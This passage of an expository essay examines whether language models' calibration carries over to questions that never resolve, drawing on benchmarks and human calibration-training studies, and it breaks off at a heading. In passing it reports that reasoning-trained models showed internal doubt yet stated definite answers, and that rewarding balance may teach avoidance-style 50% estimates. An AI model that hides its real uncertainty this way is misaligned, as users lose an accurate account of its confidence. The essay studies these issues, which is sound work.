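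The base rate may explain more. Igoe and colleagues made half the hypotheses in each field true. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect, and cells need the gene in only about 10% of gene and cell line pairs. The data on variants and traits come from a catalogue of published associations, which contains mostly positive results. A model whose probabilities reflected the usual rates would therefore be much too low in the first two fields and closer to right in the third, which is the pattern Claude Opus 5 showed.

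The effect could easily be this large. In the earlier example of an internal signal, the right probability was 80% when half the claims were true. A model that assumed only one in ten was true would assign 31%.

Igoe and colleagues told the models to assume that half the hypotheses were true. This improved calibration modestly but made the ranking worse. Either the models couldn't apply the instruction well, or expected base rates explain only part of the miscalibration.

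### Calibrating each group

At a minimum, a tester can measure the error separately for each topic. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) does this for six topics and then averages the errors with equal weight, on the grounds that a model's worst topic matters at least as much as its best in safety-critical uses. For the rivers and elections, averaging the two errors gives ten points, whereas pooling the answers gave zero.

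To remove the errors, a developer can require calibration within each group of questions. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) divides questions and their answers into non-overlapping groups. A small language model turns each question and answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm then splits the collection repeatedly, using one of the numbers each time, until each group contains only similar items. With no splits, everything is in one group, and the requirement is ordinary calibration.

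Each group then gets its own binned correction, like the plain one in the transfer experiments. Manggala and colleagues suggest at least 50 known answers per bin, so ten bins in each of 64 groups would take 32,000 answers. A group with only 60 answers gets a single bin. Every score in it becomes the group's overall hit rate, so the scores no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones within the group. To handle small groups, they offer a second version that shares some information between groups.

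The corrections by topic and by reasoning in the transfer experiments use multicalibration, which allows groups to overlap. A single question can be about history, need only school-level knowledge and be ambiguous. Detommaso and colleagues form such groups by clustering similar prompts, or by asking a language model yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is about mathematics.

They define the guarantee as follows. Within a group, take the gap between each stated probability and the share of answers given that probability that are right, square the gaps and average them. The model is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group,

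average squared gap < α / (the group's share of all questions).

The division makes the guarantee much weaker for rare topics. If α is 0.001, the typical gap must be below about 4.5 points for a group containing half of all questions, but it may be almost 32 points for a group containing 1% of them.

Detommaso and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, using four open models from 2022 and 2023. Before correction, the typical gap was about 42 points on ethics questions and 15 on history. Their best multicalibration method reduced both to about 14. But a single Platt-style correction for all topics did nearly as well on ethics, at 15 points. It fell further behind on security, with 19 points against 15. For those models, then, most of the difference between topics came from a fault that one correction could repair. (A right answer on ethics here means one that matches the exam's answer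 key, so even a gap of zero wouldn't show that a model was calibrated about whether it is wrong to kill an animal for food.)

### What if a group has no answers?

A language model can easily sort questions into groups without knowing their answers, for example by labeling the Sarajevo question as history, as a counterfactual and as a question about causes. But calculating a group's correction requires known answers, because the correction is the difference between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a question's group has no correction, Manggala and colleagues' method uses the one fitted on all the questions together, so it would correct a counterfactual about 1914 by the average error on other questions.

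Calibration on two groups of questions doesn't imply calibration where they overlap. A model could be calibrated on historical questions that have answers, and on counterfactual questions that have answers, such as those tested in randomised medical trials, but still be miscalibrated on historical counterfactuals. Suppose a model gives every claim a probability of 80%, and the four kinds of claim in the table below are equally common. The table shows how many of each kind are true.

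| | Ordinary fact | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| History | 90% | 70% |
| Medicine | 70% | 90% |

Each row and each column averages 80%, so the model is calibrated overall on history, medicine, facts and counterfactuals, yet it is off by ten points in every cell. A developer could fix this by treating each cell as a separate group, but that requires known answers in every cell, and historical counterfactuals have none. A tester would see only the other three figures, which are compatible with any figure in the fourth cell.

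The patterns found on checkable topics don't establish even the direction of a model's error on questions that never resolve. The hard-easy effect suggests that a model will be too sure of its favoured answer about Sarajevo if such questions are hard for it. But a topic is hard for a model if the model often gets it wrong, and nobody can count its errors about wars that might have happened. The biology results suggest that the model's assumptions about base rates also matter, and those could make its probability of war too high or too low.

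Topics that have answers can still give a rough idea of how large the error might be on Sarajevo. If Sarajevo were a topic drawn at random from the same pool, its error would probably fall within the range seen on the others. It isn't a random draw, because whatever leaves a question open, such as lost evidence or an event that never happened, may also change how often plausible answers are true. That range is also wide. Claude Opus 5's calibration error differed by 25 points between fields of a single science, so anyone who takes its 70% on Sarajevo to be right within a few points is assuming that it is at least as well calibrated on counterfactual history as on the best of those fields.

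## How do models state confidence on contested and unanswerable questions?

When asked whether war would have come in 1914 without the assassination, a model may give a probability of 70% or 50%, summarise historians' arguments, or decline to answer. Researchers can record which response it gives and how that changes with the wording. They can't check how often its 70% estimates are correct, so most studies of such questions measure behaviour rather than calibration.

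### Does the model notice that there is no answer?

The 2023 question set SelfAware comes from a paper with the same title as the later Kalshi study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* The paper examined 100 of the set's unanswerable questions and found five reasons why they had no certain answer: scientists disagreed, the question asked for speculation about the future, the answer was a matter of taste, there were too many unknown variables, or the question was philosophical.

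For *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) had people write 3,437 questions without definite answers, and matched them with 3,447 ordinary ones. About a sixth of the unanswerable questions were counterfactuals, such as what would have happened if the US had lost its war of independence. A model got credit for recognising an unanswerable question if its reply was similar enough to one of a list of phrases expressing uncertainty. With the similarity threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, GPT-4 missed about 25% of the unanswerable questions and wrongly flagged about 25% of the ordinary ones. Both rates were about 45% for a chat model from the Llama 2 family.

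Further training brought the Llama model level with GPT-4. Its error rate on SelfAware, which was not in its training, fell from 42% to 23%. Models needed only 256 to 512 examples to learn the distinction. A few hundred examples can teach a model when to reply "The question may be unknown because...", though not how likely war was in 1914. The habit of admitting uncertainty therefore carries over to new questions fairly easily, whether or not calibration does.

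*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some of these had unknown answers, while others were subjective, rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. On average, GPT-4o abstained on 69% of them. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Training models to reason made them abstain less. Two of the tested models had abstention rates of 71% and 66%, compared with 43% and 46% for the versions given extra reasoning training. Those versions often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable without stating this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward in training favours definite answers.

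Yet Michael and colleagues found that confidence tracks difficulty better in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. The two results are compatible, because a model might give 55% when asked for a probability and a plain "yes" when asked for an answer. The models in the abstention test also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

A high abstention rate is weak evidence of what probabilities a model would give. Another language model judged the replies, and on subjective questions it was instructed to count a balanced survey of opinions as abstaining. Its judgements matched human ones 88% of the time, but it was also given a label indicating whether the model should abstain, which may have influenced it. Kirichenko and colleagues left out the counterfactual questions that Amayuelas and colleagues had collected, because it wasn't clear that a model should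 abstain on them instead of speculating. Leaving them out seems right in the case of Sarajevo, because there is plenty of evidence about 1914, and a model that declines to estimate the chance of war withholds whatever it has learned from that evidence.

### Unsolved questions that turn out to have answers

Some unsolved questions are later solved, which makes it possible to check a model's earlier judgement. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used language models to reject questions that were vague, subjective or unsolvable in principle, and human reviewers made the final selection. Most of the 500 were about science and mathematics. The moral question about animals would not have passed, and the Sarajevo question probably wouldn't have either.

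They also built a validator, a series of prompts in which a model checks a proposed answer several times and passes it only if every check succeeds. They first tried it on very hard exam questions with known answers. About 13% of all the proposed answers were right, compared with 31% of those the validator passed. On the unsolved questions, the best model's answers passed 15% of the time. Across all the models, 144 questions had an answer that passed. Human reviewers managed to check 91 of these and accepted 10, or 11%.

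On the exam questions, an answer that passed the validator had a 31% chance of being right, but only 11% of the passing answers that reviewers checked on the unsolved questions were right. Someone relying on the exam figure would have been overconfident by 20 percentage points. A lower base rate of right answers could explain the drop. The validator passed right answers to the exam questions about three times as often as wrong ones. If that ratio stayed the same, only about 4% of all the models' answers to the unsolved questions were right. But the validator may also have become less reliable, since it often missed citations to references that didn't exist. The reviewers also didn't check a random sample.

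This test probably comes as close as any can to measuring transfer to questions that nobody could answer at the time. Its result suggests caution about assuming transfer, even for questions of fact. However, the validator gave only a pass or a fail, and a model's stated probabilities might have transferred better.

### "Unknowable" questions with known answers

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including 50 "unknowable" ones, such as what colour the kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. A model has almost no way of knowing the colour, but the researchers had checked it, so they could score the model's confidence.

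On these questions, models tended to give their answers a 25% chance of being right, although the stronger ones were right far more often than that. A human tester with internet access and a minute per question got 28% right. The stronger models may have been better at guessing than they realised. Some colours are more common on kiosks, for example, and people who write multiple-choice questions may make the right option slightly more believable than the rest. The prompt also told the models that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options", which gave them a number to use when they didn't know the answer.

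With a sample of only fifty questions, someone guessing at random would usually get between 13% and 37% right, and running the same questions three times, as the researchers did, doesn't make up for the small sample. Still, stating 25% confidence when the true rate is, for example, 45% is a calibration error, and a developer could correct it because the answers are known.

The kiosk question is an imperfect stand-in for a question that never resolves. It most resembles the question about Rome's population, except that someone recorded the kiosk's colour. The Sarajevo question is less similar, because answering it means weighing decades of argument without an agreed list of four options. A model that learned to state 45% confidence on questions like the kiosk one might have learned only how quiz writers choose wrong answers.

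### Verdicts on moral and political questions

On moral and political questions, researchers have mostly recorded models' verdicts and leanings and seldom asked them for probabilities. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models from 2024 and 2025 decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers then had another model retell each dispute without changing the underlying conflict.

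Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as might change if the same prompt were run again. Retelling the dispute in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. How the researchers asked for the verdict mattered even more. Two structured ways of asking gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers added a version with no instructions, all three verdicts matched in only 35.7% of cases. Part of this drop may come from sorting the free-form replies into five verdicts, since two people who sorted them agreed on only 66%.

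These results show a problem with measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict almost every time they saw the same text, so by that measure they were close to certain. But across the four models, nearly a quarter of verdicts changed when the story was told differently. Agreement was still informative, because the models changed their verdicts more often on disputes where their repeated answers had varied.

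Models may not show the hesitation that people often feel over moral dilemmas. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models asked to choose which patient should receive a kidney almost always picked one, even when the instructions allowed them to be undecided.

Some political leanings seem to come from post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model to give the kind of replies they want. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models before and after this stage on disputes between countries, and attributes their geopolitical bias to post-training. For Qwen and Mistral models, removing a prefix about "valid perspectives on both sides" shifted the measured leaning by at most 0.3 logits, like moving from 50% to 57%. Three other wordings of the question changed the size of the leaning by about 30% but never reversed it. Qwen also favored China when instructed to be neutral,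 so a model can hedge its answer and still lean one way.

Models from different developers also answer contested questions differently. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated replies about contentious American political issues. The default replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's won much less approval from the two sides than other replies could. All the models did worse when the user's prompt was politically charged.

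In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, likewise asks for a fair description of the significant views. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets different standards for different types of question. When asked what ought to be done, a model should present both sides unless the user asks it to argue one. It should call an issue "nuanced" only when the issue is complex.

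These rules cover how a model should write replies, but they don't determine what probability it should give. A developer who rewards balance may accidentally teach the model to say there is a 50% chance that killing animals for food is wrong, even if it would otherwise have given a different number.

### Three ways to arrive at 50%

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that war would have broken out anyway in 1914. There are at least three possible explanations:

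- Balanced evidence: the model has weighed the alliances and mobilisation plans against the earlier crises that passed without a general war, and they come out about even.
- No evidence: the model has nothing to go on, so it divides the probability equally between the options.
- Avoidance: the model has learned that a middling number is a safe reply to a contested question.

A 50% estimate based on no evidence depends on how someone divides the possibilities. If the options are war in 1914, war between 1915 and 1920, war later, and no war, an equal split gives only 25% to war in 1914. A model that reached 50% for 1914 from evidence should keep that figure and divide the other 50% among the remaining options.

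Models don't always express different confidence when evidence conflicts than when there is none. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) compares models' confidence in these two situations. Stated confidence didn't detectably differ (p = 0.99), although accuracy did (p = 0.002). Confidence measured from token probabilities and repeated sampling didn't clearly differ either. The models may still have treated the two situations differently, but a reader couldn't have told which was which from the confidence scores.

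### How new evidence can tell them apart

A coin shows why new evidence helps. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, the probability she should give to heads on the next toss is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The forecast probability of heads is 50% after one head in two tosses and also after 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first forecast rises to 60% and the second only to 51%.

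Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this idea to measure how much evidence a model's prediction is worth. They told models about 64 tosses, either by listing them or by giving the totals, and then added 16 new ones. If a is how strongly the final prediction follows the old share of heads, and S is how strongly it follows the new share, the prediction is worth

w = 16a/S

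new tosses. The right value is 64 in both cases. In nine open models, it ranged from 20 to 53 when the tosses were listed and from 9 to 151 when only the totals were given. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The wording of the question mattered too. When the prompt stated the coin's chance of heads, Llama-3.1-8B ignored the new tosses if asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred, but used them if asked for the chance of heads on the next toss. An ideal reasoner would treat these as the same question. Three models came close to the right value, between 58 and 67, when they could reason first, because they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones. Testers who want to know what a 50% answer is based on should therefore let the model reason before it answers and try more than one wording.

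The Sarajevo claim needs a different test because it concerns a single event, not a rate. By Bayes' rule, two forecasters at 50% who assign a document the same likelihood ratio will update by the same amount, however much evidence they had already seen. But that ratio depends on what each forecaster already knows. A textbook argument that the alliances made war inevitable should move someone who has never thought about 1914, but barely move a historian who has already weighed it. A newly discovered order setting a date for Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia should move both.

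A tester could give a model each of these in turn and ask it to suppose that the order is genuine. The tester could also ask it to choose a side in a bet at various odds, which may reveal a leaning that isn't apparent from the stated number. The table shows the expected shift from 50% in each case.

| Reason for the 50% | Familiar argument for war | Newly discovered attack order | Bet instead of a probability |
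|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | A little | A lot | A little |
| No evidence | A lot | A lot | A little |
| Avoidance | A little | A little | A lot, if the model leans one way |

There is some reason to think that strong models' bets will usually agree with their stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers what a model believes about an event from many of its outputs, then checks how much of this a single stated probability captures. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak ones. The agreement may be worse on contested questions, where developers have asked models to be balanced.

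Rewording the question can also expose avoidance. If a model answers 50% to "Was the war inevitable?" but 80% when asked how often war would follow in a thousand replays of 1914, the first number may have been a way to avoid answering. But the two questions differ slightly in meaning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results show that verdicts can change a lot depending on how a case is described. The tester would need to compare this shift with the shifts that rewording causes on questions nobody has a reason to avoid.

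The moral question is harder to test in this way. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) draws on the distinction between doubt about the facts and doubt about the moral principle. A tester can stipulate the facts, for instance by telling the model that the animal has no idea of its own future. If the model's answer then moves from 50%, some of its doubt was about the facts. If it stays at 50%, the model may be unsure which principle is right or may be avoiding the question, and the tester has no moral equivalent of the attack order to determine which.

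## Do people trained on checkable questions stay calibrated elsewhere?

People have taken calibration training for much longer than language models have, and psychologists have tested whether it helps on tasks the training didn't cover. Some forecasts made decades ago have also resolved by now. These are the nearest human equivalent of the Sarajevo question, because the forecasters went years without learning how accurate they were.

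### Eleven sessions of general knowledge

In the classic experiment, volunteers answered 200 two-choice questions in each of 11 sessions (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980, *Training for calibration*). For each question, they picked an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. After each session, a researcher spent a few minutes going over a graph with them that compared their probabilities with how often they had been right. Nobody told them which answers were correct, so they found out how overconfident they were without learning any facts.

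The volunteers' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of this improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The training helped modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the volunteers already used probabilities well on some tasks before they started.

People improved after a single session, which suggests they learned that they say "100%" too often. It is hard to see how anyone could become a better judge of evidence that quickly.

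*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980) reports a follow-up in which the same researchers retested 15 of the trained volunteers three months to a year later. They compared these volunteers with 12 untrained people and 8 experts. The experts were psychologists and research assistants familiar with the research on overconfidence, including the paper's two authors. Everyone answered 500 questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people. The typical gap in the table is the square root of the calibration term.

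| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Typical calibration gap | 11 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| Right when "100%" sure | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence when accuracy rose 10 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The trained group was significantly better calibrated than the other two, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted that this showed greater skill. When the questions got easier, the trained people's confidence rose less than a third as much as it should have (bottom row), and they were no better in this respect than people without training. They therefore showed the hard-easy effect, being overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the two errors cancelled at medium difficulty.

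The researchers estimated that this point was a test on which the trained group got 63% right. The group got 67% right both in its last round of training and on the new test. The volunteers may have been lucky that the new test was about as hard as the old ones. If so, they had learned the human equivalent of a correction that works only while the base rate stays the same.

All eight experts were underconfident. They had read that people are overconfident, and they seem to have overcorrected.

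### Less confidence or better judgement?

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) tested separately whether people can learn to use the probability scale and whether they can learn the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. One group then got a graph of its own calibration with a few minutes of advice, another got a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third got neither. All three groups then judged new slides.

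In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, in percentage points. A negative number means underconfidence.

| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Discrimination, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
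| Neither | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback lowered overconfidence by 8 points on the hard slides and 6 on the easy ones, where it left students slightly underconfident. The lecture, unlike the feedback, helped students tell the periods apart. It raised the share of right answers on hard slides from 57% to 71%, but the students' confidence rose as much as their accuracy on those slides, and more than their accuracy on the easy ones.

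After calibration feedback, the students' Brier score on the hard slides was 0.259, still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The group that got the lecture scored 0.233, so its forecasts were more useful even though it remained badly overconfident. Similarly, someone who reads ten books about 1914 may make better forecasts about Sarajevo and still be too sure of them.

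A more recent experiment suggests that training can lower confidence even when it is already too low. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) had 70 Canadian analysts take a three- to four-hour commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research that uses general knowledge questions. Before and after the course, the analysts judged statements about the populations of large cities true or false and gave their confidence. Both times, they also gave population ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

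The analysts were overconfident when giving ranges and underconfident about true/false statements. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, their 90% ranges contained the right number only about 56% of the time, and their confidence on the statements was 12 points too low. After the course, their ranges improved, but they became even more underconfident about the statements. Averaging the two tasks would have hidden this growing underconfidence, because the average bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, which looks like a large improvement.

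If the analysts had become better at judging what they knew, those who improved most on one task should probably have improved most on the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no such correlation. They conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. The study had no untrained group, so practice could explain some of the change, but it wouldn't obviously explain why confidence shifted in the same direction on both tasks when better calibration required opposite shifts.

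Some methods also reduce overconfidence without feedback. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look for evidence supporting the answer they have chosen and disregard the rest. They had people write down reasons for and against each answer before choosing, with moderate success. A historian can do this for the Sarajevo question as easily as for any other, but she can't tell how much it should change her confidence. The commercial course uses a similar technique, in which people assume they are wrong and explain why. Kelly and Mandel worry that it lowers everyone's confidence, including that of people who were already too cautious.

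### From trivia to petroleum engineering

Few experiments train people on one subject and test them on a clearly different one. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested 54 current and recent students of petroleum engineering. On each test, the students answered with ranges they were 80% sure contained the correct value. The first test covered general knowledge, with questions such as how many countries the Nile crosses. About half the students then received a document explaining their own overconfidence. Everyone then took a second general knowledge test, followed by one on petroleum engineering, with questions such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

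The trained students' ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time before training and 59% afterwards. On petroleum engineering the figure was 50%. The untrained students did just as well on petroleum engineering, which suggests that none of the gain carried over, although the trained students' scores alone suggest that about half of it did. Babadimas and colleagues firmly conclude only that any transfer was far from complete.

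The untrained students may also have been a poor comparison group. Of these students, 72% had already learned about calibration, usually in a university course, compared with 40% of the trained group. The researchers had also moved two students who failed a quiz on the training document into the untrained group. With so few people, either problem could have hidden a modest benefit from the training.

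Babadimas and colleagues think the students may not have recognised that the lesson applied. Someone who learns to widen her guesses about the Nile may think she doesn't need to do the same for sandstone, because it is her own field. If so, a reminder might be enough to restore the effect. Historians would also be expected to apply the lesson poorly to questions about Sarajevo, since they have more reason than most to think they know the subject.

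Other results are similarly mixed. Babadimas and colleagues describe a 1961 experiment in which Adams and Adams trained people on a series of tasks. Participants' calibration also improved on a separate task, though less than on the ones they had practised. In another experiment, from 1999, Bornstein and Zickafoose found that training on general knowledge made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories, but did not improve their calibration more broadly or their discrimination.

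Training can also help with real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report gains from short tutorials in tournaments on world politics, and think that longer training would do more. But the tutorials taught several things at once, and they couldn't tell which part helped with which kind of question. The questions in both studies resolved fairly quickly.

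### Professions with fast and slow feedback

Kelly and Mandel list weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as groups with excellent calibration, and note that all of them get prompt feedback. Studies have found overconfidence in doctors making diagnoses, cancer specialists predicting the results of clinical trials, and executives predicting the stock market. Feedback on these judgments is often slower or harder to interpret.

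Fast feedback may not be the cause of this good calibration, because these jobs differ in other ways too. A weather forecaster, for example, has records of thousands of similar days and a computer model to consult. Even if feedback is the cause, these people are calibrated about the work they do every day, and Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research in which calibration did not easily carry over from one kind of judgement to another.

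An earlier analysis by Mandel and Barnes of more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident, although they seldom receive timely feedback and might be expected to be overconfident. They were most underconfident when they were likely to be held to account. An analyst may hedge because she would be blamed more for a confident mistake than for a vague one. Where events don't correct people's probabilities, the reactions of employers and colleagues may shape them instead, and this may also be true of people who write about 1914 professionally.

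### Is practice on trivia worth it?

People who use calibration training often hope that it will improve their forecasts about distant or speculative matters. The argument is that most people are badly overconfident and training lowers their confidence. Few people are underconfident to the same degree, so the training should help in general. Several studies show at least some transfer between topics, and a defender of the training could argue that long-range questions should be no exception. Perhaps it teaches people to be honest about whatever evidence they have, in which case the quality of the evidence should matter more than how long the answer takes.

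Sceptics reply that the most impressive gains come from tests within a single subject, such as training people on trivia and then testing them on more trivia. There is also much less relevant evidence for speculative questions, and nobody has a good account of what skill is supposed to carry over.

The argument from overconfidence holds for the average across subjects, but not for every subject. Suppose people are overconfident by 10 points on three-quarters of subjects and underconfident by 5 on the rest, and training lowers their confidence by 6 points everywhere. Their average error falls from 8.75 points to 5.75, but their error on the underconfident subjects rises from 5 to 11. The training is therefore worth taking for someone who works on many subjects, but someone who cares about only one needs to know whether she is overconfident or underconfident on it. If that subject's questions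 never resolve, she can only guess from subjects whose questions do.

The idea that training makes people more honest about their evidence has less support. If it did, people would become more confident where they had been too cautious, but the analysts did not. Their confidence would also match the difficulty of the questions more closely, but the volunteers trained in 1980 were no better at that than anyone else.

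### Forecasts that took decades

The strongest evidence that some people forecast well comes from tournaments run for US intelligence agencies starting in 2011. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified the most accurate forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the Brier scores of Tetlock's programme on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and of an official control group.

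The organisers of the forecasting contests chose questions that would resolve soon and whose outcomes experts rated 10% to 90% likely. In a reply to critics who thought such contests worthless for judging rare catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether their methods work on such events. They also concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though they say no one knows how quickly.

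One of the few longer records is in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose two things that seldom change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders, even at shorter range. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders.

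This is encouraging for some questions and discouraging for others, and the short-range results hinted at which. But the study compares people who knew more about a subject with people who knew less, not people with and without calibration training. It shows how far into the future knowledge of a subject helps, but leaves open how far training on other subjects does.

Rare events also make good scores easy to get. If 5% of countries in a set acquire nuclear weapons, a forecaster who gives every country a 5% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0475.

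The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 existential-risk tournament, which gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts, comes closer to testing whether skill on short-range questions transfers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because the most important questions take decades to resolve and those that resolve quickly may not matter. They proposed asking both kinds of question together, along with questions about what other forecasters would say.

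*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, reported that the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 1%, and the median expert gave it 6%. Months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap. The short-range questions that had resolved by 2025 did not settle the disagreement either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate on those questions overall, and found little relation between a person's accuracy and how worried that person was about the long run.

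The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. One surprise can't show that anyone is badly calibrated. But most of the superforecasters had earned that title on questions about world politics, and on this question about AI, which was changing unusually fast, they were further off than the experts.

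### What a late answer can show

A forecaster gets no feedback while making a 25-year forecast, just as she gets none on a question that never resolves. If people who were calibrated on one-year questions turned out to be calibrated on 25-year ones, that would be good evidence that calibration can survive without feedback. Such evidence would be particularly useful for a question like the one about sea level in 2300, where time is the only obstacle to resolving it.

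A long-range study would provide less evidence about calibration on questions like those about Sarajevo or killing animals, which waiting doesn't settle. Its organisers leave out such questions from the start because they need ones that someone can score decades later.

Calibration on long-range forecasts is also hard to judge even when every question resolves, because the outcomes may share a cause. Suppose that in 1988 a forecaster had given each of the 14 non-Russian republics of the Soviet Union a 20% chance of independence within ten years. If she were well calibrated, about three should have become independent, but all 14 had by the end of 1991. Those outcomes had largely the same cause, so they are worth little more than one as evidence about her calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that a coherent forecaster who gets no feedback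 should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards them as independent. They suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", two years after Lichtenstein published the classic training experiment.

Tetlock and colleagues also point out that, with catastrophes, we might have to wait centuries to learn who was well calibrated, and would still have seen only one run of history. Nobody knows how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. We will learn little even from the question about extinction if people are still here in 2100. A forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival 99%, and one who gave extinction 6% gave survival 94%, so survival would favour the first by a factor of only 1.05.

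A better study of transfer would train a random half of a large group of forecasters on questions that resolve quickly, have everyone forecast many unrelated events 20 years away, and then compare the two halves' calibration once the 20 years had passed. This is feasible, but the result would come too late to guide anyone now.

### From people to language models

The students who got calibration feedback on their judgements of artworks became less overconfident but no better at telling periods apart. Similarly, the model that Igoe and colleagues trained on two fields of biology kept much of its gain in calibration on the third field, but almost none of its gain in discrimination. In both cases, learning to use the probability scale seems to be easier than learning which answers to believe.

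But training works differently in people and models. The volunteers in 1980 saw a summary of 200 answers and could apply its lesson to a new task only if they remembered it and recognised that it was relevant. Training a model changes the numbers it uses to process every question, so the effect can spread to new subjects without any such recognition. Transfer could therefore be wider in models than in people, and could change a model's confidence on subjects where it was already right.

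The case for training people on trivia depends on most people being overconfident. Models are often overconfident too, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave biological hypotheses probabilities that were too low. A developer therefore can't assume, as someone running a course for managers perhaps can, that lowering confidence will help on average.

Models are not bound by the limits of human training. The volunteers' confidence rose by only 3 points when their accuracy rose by 10. Confidence rose roughly as little in the ordinary chat models that Michael and colleagues tested, but it rose by about 8 points on a comparable scale in models trained to reason before answering. Models are also easier to experiment on. A developer can train one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and ask both the same questions, whereas Babadimas and colleagues had to compare two groups of students who had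 taken different courses before the experiment began.

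## Why can the transfer not be checked directly?

Suppose a developer asks two copies of a model, only one of them trained for calibration, whether war would have broken out in 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo. The trained copy says 60% and the untrained copy says 90%. The training clearly changed something, but a short argument suggests that no such experiment can show whether the model became better calibrated on questions like this one:

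1. To check calibration, a tester compares stated probabilities with answers.
2. Questions that never resolve supply no answers.
3. So two worlds could agree on everything a tester will ever observe, while the model is calibrated on these questions in one world and badly miscalibrated in the other.

A test's result can depend only on what the tester observes, so it would be the same in both worlds and wrong in one of them.

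### Two worlds with the same records

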